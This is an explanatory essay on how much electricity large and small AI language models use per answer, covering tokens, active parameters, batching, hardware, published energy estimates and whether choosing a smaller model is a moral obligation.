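# The environmental cost of using large AI models, and whether choosing a smaller one is a moral matter

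## What a user chooses when choosing a model

Companies that run AI chatbots usually offer several language models, from small, fast ones to large ones that cost many times as much. The large ones usually use more electricity per answer, and in most countries some electricity still comes from burning fuel. Choosing a model therefore has a small environmental effect, and people disagree about whether it is also a moral choice.

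A user might want help writing an email of about 150 words asking a landlord to repair a boiler. The menu lists a small, fast model, a large model, and the same large model with extended reasoning, which makes it work through the request at length before answering. Any of these would produce an email the user could send. The menu gives no energy figures. Occasional chat like this is light use compared with that of heavy users, such as programmers who keep coding agents running for most of the working day.

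### Tokens and parameters

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that 100 tokens make about 75 words. The boiler email is about 200 tokens long. The model produces tokens one at a time and does a new round of computation for each, so a long answer takes more electricity than a short one from the same model.

The computation uses the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine which token comes next. Developers set those numbers in training, by running the model over huge amounts of text and adjusting them slightly whenever it predicts the next token badly. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A user who picks a model from the menu triggers only inference. Every model on the list has already been trained, so choosing one over another can't save the electricity that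 training used. Analysts who want a full account sometimes also assign each answer a share of the training emissions, dividing the total across all the requests they expect the model to serve. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) describes this method and reports that inference may account for more than 90 percent of the computing over a language model's lifetime.

A model's size is its number of parameters. In the simplest design, the model uses all of them to produce every token. Many large models instead use a design called a mixture of experts, in which parts of the model consist of parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters that work on a given token are the active parameters. Mixtral, an older model of this kind, has 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion for each token. Its computation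 per token therefore matches that of an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, but the chips must still hold all 47 billion parameters in memory. The design is also harder to engineer. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), the router's choices produce irregular patterns of memory access that the chips' software handles poorly, and operators have to keep any one expert from becoming a bottleneck.

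A "bigger" model can therefore be one with more total parameters or one with more active parameters, and the amount of computation depends on the active ones. *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's description of a model it released in 2026, reports 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. The router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. Kimi K3 has about sixty times as many total parameters as Mixtral, but only eight times as many active ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is smaller, with 125 billion parameters and 6 billion active, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes.

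### What the menus offer and what the companies publish

The menus of late 2026 are more complicated than the one in the email example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists five levels of thinking: Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. With GPT-6 selected, every level up to Extra High runs the same model, GPT-6 Sol, so a subscriber who moves the slider within that range gets more reasoning but not a larger model. Pro runs a different model, GPT-6 Astra. People on the free plan get GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of its family. Their one extra option, Think, also runs Luna, so they can't choose a larger model.

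In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, paying users choose the model and the reasoning setting separately. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) describes the three tiers offered that summer: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a compromise between speed and power; and Luna, built for speed. Eligible users could pair each tier with different reasoning settings.

None of these names shows how many parameters a model has. Moonshot AI and Alibaba let anyone download the models described above, so their sizes are public, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* puts a model from another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, at 1.6 trillion parameters. The big American companies mostly don't publish their models' sizes. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers each year, gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points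 for basic information about their models, a category that includes size. Anthropic was not on that list, but its *Models overview* gives prices and text limits for its Claude models and no parameter counts. Developers that publish a model's size don't necessarily publish its energy figures. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* names ten companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that disclose none of the key environmental information about building their models.

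Outsiders try to estimate the model sizes that companies don't publish. One method tests how many obscure facts a model can recall and compares its score with those of 89 models whose size is public. Thompson, who keeps a table of AI models, cites this method's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. That estimate is probably too high, because around a tenth of the test questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and correcting these and a flaw in the scoring lowers the method's estimates considerably. Even an accurate total would not show how many of the parameters are active.

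That leaves the user with the tier and the price. For a million tokens of output, Anthropic charges $0.50 for Claude Haiku 5.5, $10 for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $40 for Fable 5.2. This eightyfold spread surely reflects, at least partly, the cost of running the models, but price is an unreliable measure of size. Opus 4.1, an older model in the same tier as Opus 5.5, costs $75. A customer cannot tell how much of the drop from $75 to $20 comes from fewer active parameters, better chips or competition.

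### Three choices in one

A user who chooses a higher-tier model may be choosing more parameters, more tokens per answer, or more steps per task, and these increases often come together.

The extra tokens are mostly reasoning tokens, text that a model writes to work through a problem before it answers and that the user may never see. Anthropic's *Choosing the right Claude model*, written for an earlier generation of models, says that Opus uses up customers' allowance fastest because it reasons more deeply than the smaller Haiku and Sonnet. In some products, users cannot turn the reasoning off. Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, and its default effort is the maximum. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 also always reason, but they adapt the length to the problem, so a boiler email should get little reasoning.

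Computation grows roughly with active parameters times tokens, so the comparison below uses that product to show how the choices combine. The small model has as many active parameters as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the large one has as many as Kimi K3, and each writes the 200-token email. The comparison assumes that reasoning, when used, adds 4,000 tokens, and it leaves out the work of reading the request.

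| How the email gets written | Active parameters | Tokens written | Computation (small model without reasoning = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no reasoning | 6 billion | 200 | 1 |
| Large model, no reasoning | 104 billion | 200 | 17 |
| Small model, with reasoning | 6 billion | 4,200 | 21 |
| Large model, with reasoning | 104 billion | 4,200 | 364 |

On these assumptions, the small model with reasoning uses more computation than the large model without it. A user who picks the small model to reduce environmental impact loses that saving if they then turn up its reasoning.

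The number of steps also multiplies the total. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, repeatedly calling itself and other software. A coding agent, for example, reads files, edits them, runs a test, reads the error and tries again. If it takes 50 steps and writes 1,000 tokens at each, one task on the large model takes over 4,000 times the computation of the small model's email. Larger models tend to be used for longer tasks because companies market them that way (Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 for "long-horizon agentic work"). But a larger model doesn't always take more steps, since a stronger model may finish in ten steps a task that a weaker one fails to finish in fifty.

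All these ratios compare computation, and electricity use is not exactly proportional to computation. Operators process many users' requests on the same chips at once, which is called batching. This lowers the energy per answer, but it works better for some models and loads than for others.

### From electricity to emissions

The unit for the electricity behind an answer is the watt-hour (Wh), which is 3,600 joules, or what a ten-watt bulb uses in six minutes. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household bill. Emissions come in grams of CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent: an amount of greenhouse gases expressed as the carbon dioxide that would warm the climate equally. The bridge between the two is carbon intensity, the grams of CO2e that a grid emits per kilowatt-hour. As Kim and colleagues set it out,

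emissions = energy × carbon intensity.

At a carbon intensity of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, an answer that used one watt-hour of electricity would cause 0.4 grams of emissions. The same answer would cause less on a cleaner grid, but no model menu shows the user which grid supplies the data centre.

### Better, required, blameworthy

Guilt about using AI spread along with a few striking figures, such as the estimate in Fortune's *How much water does AI use?* that ChatGPT consumed 519 millilitres of water to write a 100-word email, or the rule of thumb that a chatbot question takes ten times the energy of a Google search. In a 2025 poll, EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, 72 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about those impacts. In *GPTFootprint* (2025), researchers showed people the footprint of their own ChatGPT use, and several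 reported guilt. *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, an article in the newsletter Sustainability by Numbers, describes climate-conscious people who feel guilty about using ChatGPT and judge others for it.

Sources disagree about whether one person's use of AI matters. ABC News' *AI is an energy and water hog* (2026) says every query adds to the damage and reports experts' advice to use AI less. Sustainability by Numbers argues that individual use is too small to matter and tells regular users of text chatbots to stop worrying. Philosophers call a general version of this second view the inefficacy objection, which holds that a person has no duty to cut emissions because their share makes no difference.

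Both sides can have their arithmetic right. Innes (2026), in *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use*, grants that a single text prompt is negligible but points out that the billions people send every day are not. The two sides still disagree about what a tiny share of a large total means for the person who adds it, and more precise measurement alone will not settle that. Much of the dispute is also about whether to use AI at all. The Star's *Can you choose an AI model that harms the planet less?* (2025) addresses the narrower question of which model to use. That choice is easier on users because they can still use AI for tasks such as writing an email.

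Even the narrower choice raises three questions. One is whether the smaller model is better, which depends on the results. If both models write a usable note to the landlord and the smaller one uses less electricity, it is better for the environment and nothing of value is lost. A researcher says in Knowable Magazine's *Four ways to reduce energy use with AI chatbots*, "You don't need to use a trillion-parameter model for editing an email." But the larger model can be better if the smaller one's drafts are so clumsy that the user asks for twenty of them.

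Even if choosing the smaller model is better, it may not be a duty, just as giving a stranger one's umbrella is good but not required. Official advice does not settle the question. In *Sustainability*, the British environment department, Defra, tells teams that build with AI to "default to the smallest model that meets the need", while Anthropic tells developers who are unsure to start with Opus 5.5, the second most expensive of its four current models. Defra is trying to save energy and money, and Anthropic is trying to get the work done well, so a user could follow either without deciding whether choosing the smaller model is a duty.

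A user who picks the large model is not necessarily to blame, even if the choice is wrong, because blame usually also requires some knowledge and some control. Users may have neither. In a company's ChatGPT workspace, an administrator can decide which models are available, and a Business setting can add thinking automatically even when the user has selected Instant. An energy label, which would show users a model's energy use when they choose, would remove part of the excuse of ignorance, but it would not give control to someone whose employer had made the choice.

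A user can have a moral reason to choose the smaller model, and that choice can be better, without being required. Philosophers call a reason that counts for or against an act but can be outweighed by other reasons a pro tanto reason. For example, a promise to be home by six is a reason to leave the office at half past five. If a colleague collapses at twenty-five past, the promise is still a reason to leave, but leaving would be clearly wrong. A reason's moral weight is how strong the opposing reasons must be to outweigh it. If the reason to choose the smaller model comes from harm to the climate, its weight depends on the expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability and then summed.

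"Too small to matter" can mean that the environmental reason for choosing the smaller model has no weight, or that it has very little. The difference affects the boiler email, where the user gives up nothing by taking the smaller model. If the reason has no weight, either model is an equally good choice, but if it has a little, the user has more reason to pick the smaller one, though saving even a minute's editing with the larger model would outweigh it. Even then, ignoring so slight a reason may not be wrong, since philosophers disagree about whether people must always do what they have most reason to do.

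For the programmer with an agent running all day, the difference in electricity use between the small model and the large one may be thousands of times greater than for one email, so any climate reason to choose the small one is stronger. The reasons against it are stronger too, because a weaker model that breaks the code can waste an afternoon of the programmer's time, and its failed attempts also use electricity.

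## How an answer uses electricity

The electricity an answer uses depends on the amount of computation, how busy the chips are when the request arrives, and how much power the rest of the data centre draws.

### One request from start to finish

The request goes to a server whose AI chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), hold the model's parameters in memory. The model first reads the prompt. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, the chip can process its tokens together and use each parameter it fetches from memory for many tokens at once. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) puts this stage at hundreds to thousands of operations for every byte fetched. This keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, so reading the prompt uses little energy per token.

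The model can't write its tokens together in this way, because each depends on those before it. For every new token the chip has to fetch all the active parameters again, and it does only about one operation per byte, so the arithmetic circuits spend most of their time waiting for data. Moving the data takes energy too. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, fills 35 gigabytes. Adolf calculates that fetching all of it once from data-centre memory takes about 1.1 joules, using figures for memory made in 2017. (A joule is one watt for one second.)

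Memory also limits the speed. Apple's M5 Ultra desktop chip can fetch 1.2 terabytes a second. A 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter fills 54 gigabytes, and the chip has to fetch all of it for each token, so it can write at most 22 tokens a second. Apple measured just under 20.

Because of this waiting, writing a token uses more energy than reading a token of the prompt. Johnson (2026), in *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference*, assumes it uses three to five times as much, but this figure comes from a formula whose results differed from Johnson's own test measurements by about 40 percent on average.

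As the model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token so far, so it does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the conversation and takes up memory that the server could otherwise use for other people's requests.

Besides the AI chips, the server's ordinary processors, memory and network equipment use electricity, and so do the building's cooling and power conversion. Operators express the building's share as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity the whole facility draws divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, every watt-hour of computing takes another 0.2 Wh for cooling and other overhead. Johnson uses 1.2 for the largest operators and adds 25 percent to the chips' energy for the rest of the server. *The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain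 and Coignion, 2026) uses a PUE of 1.56. Google reports a total of about 1.7 times the energy of the active AI chips, including machines that stand idle in case demand rises (cited in Yang and Armour, 2026, *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*). Many published measurements cover only the chips, so the full amount is higher by half or more.

### The formula, and Epoch AI's estimate

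To produce a token, a model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. This gives a way to estimate energy from the bottom up:

energy = (2 × active parameters × tokens) ÷ achieved operations per joule × PUE.

The achieved operations per joule are the operations a server completes each second, divided by the watts it draws. They fall far short of what the chip's specifications suggest, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it achieves.

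The research group Epoch AI used this method in 2025 to estimate the energy GPT-4o used to answer an ordinary ChatGPT question. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the estimate is dated, but it shows where each number comes from.

OpenAI had not published GPT-4o's size, so Epoch AI assumed 400 billion parameters, the top of its range of guesses, with a quarter of them, or 100 billion, active. It also assumed an answer of 500 tokens, nearly twice the average in a large collection of chatbot conversations. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the answer would take 100 trillion operations.

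An Nvidia H100, the chip Epoch AI assumed, can do 989 trillion operations a second at its peak, so the answer would take one chip a tenth of a second. At 10 percent utilisation, it takes a full second. The H100 is rated at 700 watts, but its share of the power used by the server and the building brings this to as much as 1,500 watts. Epoch AI assumed that the equipment draws 70 percent of that on average, or 1,050 watts. This figure already includes the PUE, so applying it again would count it twice. One second at 1,050 watts is 1,050 joules, and dividing by 3,600 gives about 0.3 Wh.

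The table repeats the calculation with a tenth of the active parameters, and then with ten times the tokens.

| | Epoch AI's case | A tenth of the active parameters | Ten times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens written | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Operations | 100 trillion | 10 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Chip time at 10 percent utilisation | 1 second | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds |
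| Power, with overhead | 1,050 W | 1,050 W | 1,050 W |
| Energy | 0.3 Wh | 0.03 Wh | 3 Wh |

If the smaller model writes ten times as many tokens, the two changes cancel out and the answer again takes 0.3 Wh. The 50-step coding task from the earlier comparison, which totals 50,000 tokens, would take about 30 Wh on the larger model, not counting the energy used to process the files the agent reads.

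The popular claim that a chatbot question uses ten times as much energy as a Google search is based on an older estimate of 3 Wh per question and a Google figure from 2009. The 3 Wh estimate was calculated for less efficient chips and, above all, much longer exchanges, with 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output.

The 10 percent utilisation figure is probably the least certain part of Epoch AI's calculation. The evidence for it is indirect and comes from prices. At about $2 an hour to rent an H100, a chip running at its peak could write a million tokens of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, for 22 cents. Companies that hosted the model charged an average of $3.50 for the same amount. If competition keeps prices close to costs, their chips must have been running at a tenth of their peak or less, but part of the price could also be profit or other expenses. Under other assumptions, Epoch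 AI's estimate ranges from about 0.1 Wh at the low end to between 1 and 4 Wh at the high end.

The 0.3 Wh figure is also for a short, typed question. Epoch AI estimates about 2.5 Wh for a question with 10,000 tokens of input, the length of a long magazine article, and almost 40 Wh with 100,000 tokens. Energy use rises faster than the length because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones. Epoch AI expects that newer designs can use much less energy on long inputs, so 40 Wh is probably too high for current models. Processing the input takes little of the energy for an email, but it can take most of the energy when an agent works through a large codebase.

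### Why a busy chip uses less energy per token

Epoch AI's 10 percent is possible only because the chip processes many people's requests at once. When a server handles a batch of requests, it fetches the model's parameters once per step and uses them to generate the next token of every conversation in the batch. In a batch of 32 conversations, each accounts for one thirty-second of the energy used by that fetch, whereas a conversation processed alone would account for all of it.

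A chip also draws some electricity whether or not it is doing any work. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this static power. A half-idle chip still draws it but produces fewer tokens, so each token accounts for a larger share.

Yang and Armour measured how load affects the energy used per token on a server with eight H100 GPUs. They first kept the server full, then sent it one request at a time. With one request, the server wrote tokens about 11 times more slowly, but its power draw fell only by a factor of 1.5. Each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average, with a range of 2.9 to 18.5 times depending on the model and task. Chung and colleagues tested H100s and the newer B200 and found that larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five.

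The first few requests to share a chip save the most energy. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) reports that energy per written token falls roughly with the logarithm of the batch size. Larger batches still save some energy. In *TokenPowerBench* (2025), increasing the batch from 32 requests to 256 cut the energy per token of a 70-billion-parameter model by about a quarter.

Batching saves much less energy when the prompt is long and the answer short. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared batches of 16 requests with single requests, all for ten-token answers. Batching cut energy per token more than sixfold when the prompt was about 500 tokens long, but by only around 15 percent when it was about 4,000. This is presumably because most of the work with the longer prompt was processing the prompt itself,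 which keeps a chip busy even for one user.

Memory also limits how many answers a chip can generate at once, because long answers need large key-value caches. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen3 32B, a model from Alibaba, on one B200 chip, both for ordinary conversation and for hard science questions with reasoning on. The chip could handle 512 conversations at once but only 128 reasoning tasks. The reasoning answers were 11 times as long and used about twice the energy per token, so each took 2,192 joules, 23 times the 95 joules for a conversational answer. The "ten times the tokens" column above is therefore probably too low for answers that are long because of reasoning.

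Operators can't simply make batches as large as memory allows, because larger batches make every user wait longer for each token. People choosing a model can't see how operators balance batch size against speed, and the same model may use several times more electricity per token at a quiet hour than at a busy one.

All these figures are averages, which spread a server's electricity use evenly over its tokens. An extra request that joins a half-empty batch adds less than the average, because the chip would have fetched the parameters anyway. But if enough people send extra requests, the operator has to run another server.

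### Dividing power by speed

The bottom-up formula needs a parameter count, which is often secret, and a guess at utilisation. Another method needs neither:

energy per token = server power ÷ tokens written per second.

Adolf applies it to Apple's desktop figures. The M5 Ultra drew about 300 watts at its peak and generated 19.7 tokens a second with the 27-billion-parameter model, which is about 15 joules per token, or 2 Wh for a 500-token answer. This is an upper limit, because the average draw is lower than the peak. Apple also ran the model at 16 bits per parameter, which is demanding. Adolf estimates that a four-bit version would use a third to a quarter as much energy.

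This method is accurate only if its figures for power and speed are. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) reports a case where an estimate put a small model's energy use at 4.1 times the measured value. An error in the speed can distort the result even more. Someone using a chatbot sees only their own answer appear, at perhaps 50 tokens a second, while the server may be generating thousands of tokens a second for everyone in the batch. Dividing the whole server's power by one user's speed attributes the whole batch's electricity to that user.

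### When size is a poor guide to energy

If every model ran on the same chips at the same utilisation, energy use would rise in proportion to active parameters and tokens. In practice, servers differ in several ways, so a larger model can use less energy than a smaller one.

Mixture-of-experts models show most clearly that energy use depends on a model's total size as well as its active parameters. Chung and colleagues compared a Qwen3 model that has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, with one that uses all of its 32 billion. The first used 3.56 times less energy per token, well short of the more than tenfold saving that the formula predicts. A much bigger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters and 22 billion active, used more energy than the 32-billion one even though it does less computation per token, because it needs several chips just to hold its parameters.

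A small model can also use more energy than a larger one if it writes much more. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026) gave the same 15 prompts to small models on a home graphics card. A model with 0.8 billion parameters used 2,244 joules per prompt with reasoning on, while a model with 7 billion parameters and no reasoning used 821. The smaller model used about a quarter as much energy per token but wrote far more tokens. Across the many open models that Yang and Armour tested, the number of tokens predicted energy use better than the number of active parameters did, though not reliably.

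The electricity an answer uses also depends on the hardware. Chung and colleagues found that, under the same limits on waiting time, the newer B200 chip used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35 percent. In the worst case it used 53 percent more. A company that runs its flagship model on new chips and its budget model on old ones narrows the gap in energy use between the two models.

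Operators can also store each parameter in fewer bits, so there is less data to fetch. In Yang and Armour's tests, going from 16 bits to 8 cut energy use by about a quarter with no measurable loss of quality. This works best on a busy server. Chung and colleagues found that with only 8 to 16 requests in a batch, the 8-bit versions used more energy in all seven comparisons, because converting between formats adds work. Using fewer bits doesn't always save more energy. Guégain and Coignion found that four-bit versions of small models used less energy than either the six-bit or two-bit versions.

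Storing input saves the most electricity for heavy users. Suppose a coding agent works with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and calls the model 50 times. If the server processed all of that text again on every call, this alone would use over 100 Wh by Epoch AI's estimate. If the server keeps the key-value cache between calls, it processes the text once, using about 2 Wh, and afterwards processes only what is new. For this reason alone, two programmers using the same model for the same task could use very different amounts of electricity.

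### Is a small model on one's own laptop greener?

It seems reasonable to think that running a model on a laptop uses less electricity than running one in a data centre. A laptop draws a few tens of watts at most while generating text, needs no cooling plant, and can only run a fairly small model. Kannan, Firke and colleagues (2026), in *GreenBench*, appear to confirm this. They ran five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on a MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 Pro chip and reported 0.09 to 0.25 joules per token, which they describe as 30 to 40 times better than data-centre GPUs "in single-user deployment".

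For the data-centre side of the comparison, Kannan and colleagues use a figure of 4 joules per token for an H100 running a 7-billion-parameter model. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, dividing 400 watts by 100 tokens a second, the speed of a chip writing for one person. They acknowledge that serving many requests at once justifies a data-centre chip's power use, but they did not test batching. The figure therefore does not fit the choice between a laptop and a chatbot, because a chatbot user does not have an H100 to themselves.

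The ratio is also too high, because the multiples at the top of its range compare a smaller model on the laptop with a larger one on the H100. The H100 figure is for a 7-billion-parameter model. The two models of that size on the laptop used 0.20 and 0.22 joules per token, which makes the laptop about 20 times more efficient.

The laptop figures are also doubtful. Kannan and colleagues measured only the processor and graphics circuits, at a peak of 0.47 watts, and left out the memory, which is heavily used. They assumed 10 watts for the laptop as a whole. With the same Apple software tool, *Bare-Metal Tensor Virtualization* (2026) recorded about 8 watts for the chip alone on an older M2 Pro, which makes 0.47 watts hard to believe. *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (2026) puts the power draw of a whole desktop Mac with that chip at about 40 watts,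 and its energy use at 2.7 joules per token for an 11-billion-parameter model. Some of the speeds look wrong too. The smallest model's file is 2 gigabytes, and the laptop can read 273 gigabytes a second from memory, which allows about 137 tokens a second if it reads the whole file for each token. Kannan and colleagues report 176 for very short answers. Because of an arithmetic error, the values in their carbon column are about 100 times lower than their own formula gives.

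Batched serving changes the comparison completely, as the table shows.

| Where the model runs | Parameters | Joules per token | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one user | 7 billion | 4.0 | Estimate for the chip | Kannan and colleagues |
| MacBook Pro (M4 Pro), one user | 9 billion | 0.25 | Whole laptop, at an assumed 10 W | Kannan and colleagues |
| Home graphics card, one user | 7 billion | 2.5 | Card only, measured | Zähl and colleagues |
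| B200, batch of 512 | 32 billion | 0.15 | Chip only, measured | Chung and colleagues |

Multiplying the B200's figure by 1.7, Google's factor for overhead, gives about 0.26 joules per token. So even if the laptop draws only 10 watts, a busy data-centre chip runs a model more than three times as large for about the same energy per token. If the laptop draws 40 watts, its 9-billion-parameter model uses about four times as much energy per token as the larger model in the data centre.

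These rows mix different models and machines. Guégain and Coignion ran a cleaner test, using the same small models on two phones and on a server with an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip. The phones used about three times as much energy per token as the server did with batching. Without batching, the server used 5.4 times as much as it did with batching, and therefore more than the phones. This explains how GreenBench could reach its result, because personal devices do use less energy than a data-centre chip that serves one person. The threefold gap shrinks to roughly twofold after adding the paper's own allowances for data-centre overhead and losses in the phone's charger. When Guégain and Coignion include the manufacture of the devices, the phones' emissions are five to seven times the server's, but that depends on their assumption that a phone's life ends with its battery.

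*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) also gives a higher figure for local use, at 5.9 to 10.3 Wh per question on a large desktop Mac compared with about 1.6 Wh in the cloud. This is weaker evidence because the cloud figure is an assumption from earlier literature and the models were different.

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) make the best case for the laptop in *Intelligence per Watt*. They too found personal machines less efficient when running the same model, with data-centre chips delivering at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt even when handling one question at a time. But they simulated a system that sends easy questions to small models on personal machines and only the hard ones to large models in the cloud. It used 60 to 80 percent less energy than sending everything to the large models. The simulated cloud handled 16 requests at a time, so a busier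 one would probably have narrowed the gap.

The saving in that simulation comes from using smaller models, and it doesn't show that a laptop is the best place to run them. Someone whose only alternative is a very large model in the cloud may well save energy by running a smaller one locally. Where a small model is also available in the cloud, Guégain and Coignion advise picking the most efficient model that does the job and running it there. People have other reasons to run models at home, especially privacy, and occasional chat uses little energy. At 2.5 joules per token, the graphics card would write the 200-token boiler email for about 500 joules, less than a ten-watt bulb uses in a minute. A programmer whose agent writes 50,000 tokens per task on the same card would use about 35 Wh each time.

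## Measured energy use of small and large models

A large commercial model uses about 0.3 watt-hours to answer a short typed question, and a small model probably uses a tenth of that or less. Long reasoning raises the large model's use to several watt-hours per answer, and a coding agent can use tens of watt-hours on one task. The figure for short questions is the best supported, though only Google has explained how it metered its own service.

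### Short answers from large models

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. They metered the machines that ran the app, added the electricity used by standby machines and the buildings, and divided the total by the number of prompts. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the servers' ordinary processors and memory used 0.06 Wh, and standby machines and building overhead used 0.02 Wh each. The 0.24 Wh total excludes training, outside networks and users' devices.

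Google calculated this median by ranking models rather than individual prompts. It averaged the energy per prompt for each model behind the app, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. A very long request to another model therefore has almost no effect on the result, but moving most users to a smaller model could lower it sharply. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. They attribute a 23-fold reduction to improvements in the models, but some of that may come from a smaller model now handling the middle prompt.

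OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, but he did not say which models or equipment the number covered, or what kind of average it was.

Researchers who can't meter these services have to estimate their energy use. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025; published in *Joule* in 2026), Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues simulated 10,000 queries to open models with more than 200 billion parameters. They took text-generation speeds from Nvidia's tests of fully loaded H100 servers, assumed that the servers drew around 70 percent of their maximum power, and varied the length of the answers around a median of 300 tokens. The median query used 0.31 Wh, and the middle half used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

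In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) estimated the energy use of 30 commercially hosted models from how quickly they answer external requests. Their estimate for a short query to GPT-4o is 0.42 Wh. Because speed alone doesn't determine energy use, they also had to guess the hardware and assume that each server handles eight requests at once. If the real batches are larger, their figures are too high.

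In the newest calculation, *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (November 2026), Garland and Heneghan modelled four designs that resemble recent open models, including Kimi K3, running on Nvidia's H200 chips. General chat averaged 0.26 Wh per request. At least in this calculation, the growth in total parameters since GPT-4o has not increased the energy used for an ordinary answer.

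All five figures lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, but only Google's is a documented measurement. The figures are also not all independent, because Garland and Heneghan took several assumptions from Oviedo and colleagues, including the power draw and the allowance for spare machines. Still, Google's measurement is close to the estimates calculated from open models, so 0.3 Wh is a reasonable figure for an ordinary chat answer.

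Users of the latest commercial models have little other information about energy use. The company figures that Garland and Heneghan could compare with theirs came from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and all were more than a year old. Microsoft's figure comes from the simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, which covers open models, not a Microsoft product. Mistral has published emissions and water use for a 400-token answer. The comparison includes no figures from Anthropic, Meta or xAI, and none of the company figures covers GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2.

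### How much a smaller model saves

Meta's Llama 3.1 family offers the cleanest comparison of sizes, because its models share a design and use all their parameters for every token. In 2025 MIT Technology Review reported energy figures from Chung and colleagues' ML.ENERGY benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter model used about 114 joules per response and the 405-billion-parameter model about 6,700. Elsworth and colleagues note that the magazine doubled the measured energy to account for overhead. Google's own factor of about 1.7 would lower both figures but leave their ratio unchanged.

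The small model used 0.03 watt-hours and the large one used 1.9. The large model has 51 times as many parameters and used 59 times as much energy, so energy use rose slightly faster than size.

Other measurements give a slightly slower rise. Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas (2025), in *From Prompts to Power*, measured Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and Oviedo and colleagues simulated the same two. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) covers Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models on the narrower task of sorting texts into categories.

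| Models compared | Ratio of parameters | Ratio of energy | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 and 405 billion | 51 | 59 | ML.ENERGY, measured |
| Llama 3.1, 70 and 405 billion | 5.8 | 4.4 | Caravaca and colleagues, measured |
| Llama 3.1, 70 and 405 billion | 5.8 | 4.3 | Oviedo and colleagues, simulated |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 and 72 billion | 10 | 7 | *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy*, measured |

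Within one family of this simple design, the parameter count predicts the energy ratio fairly well, but the absolute figures are less stable. A later version of the ML.ENERGY benchmark puts Llama 3.1 405B at 0.21 Wh before overhead, less than a quarter of the 0.93 Wh behind the magazine's comparison. Both numbers in a ratio should therefore come from the same round of tests. Dividing the new figure for the large model by the old one for the small model (0.21 by 0.03 Wh, which also treat overhead differently) would give a ratio of about 7 instead of 59.

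Across model families, size is a much weaker guide to energy use. Caravaca and colleagues made over 32,500 measurements on 21 combinations of chips. They started with 55 open models and altered some of them one feature at a time, such as by adding or removing layers, to get 155 architectures. They measured only the graphics chips' energy use. Parameter count explained about half of the variation in energy per prompt, and some models of equal size differed almost tenfold. Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's OPT-2.7B are nearly the same size, but the Meta model used more than twice as much energy on the same chip with the same number of prompts. The Meta model has 32 layers, compared with Gemma's 18, and each token has to pass through every layer in turn.

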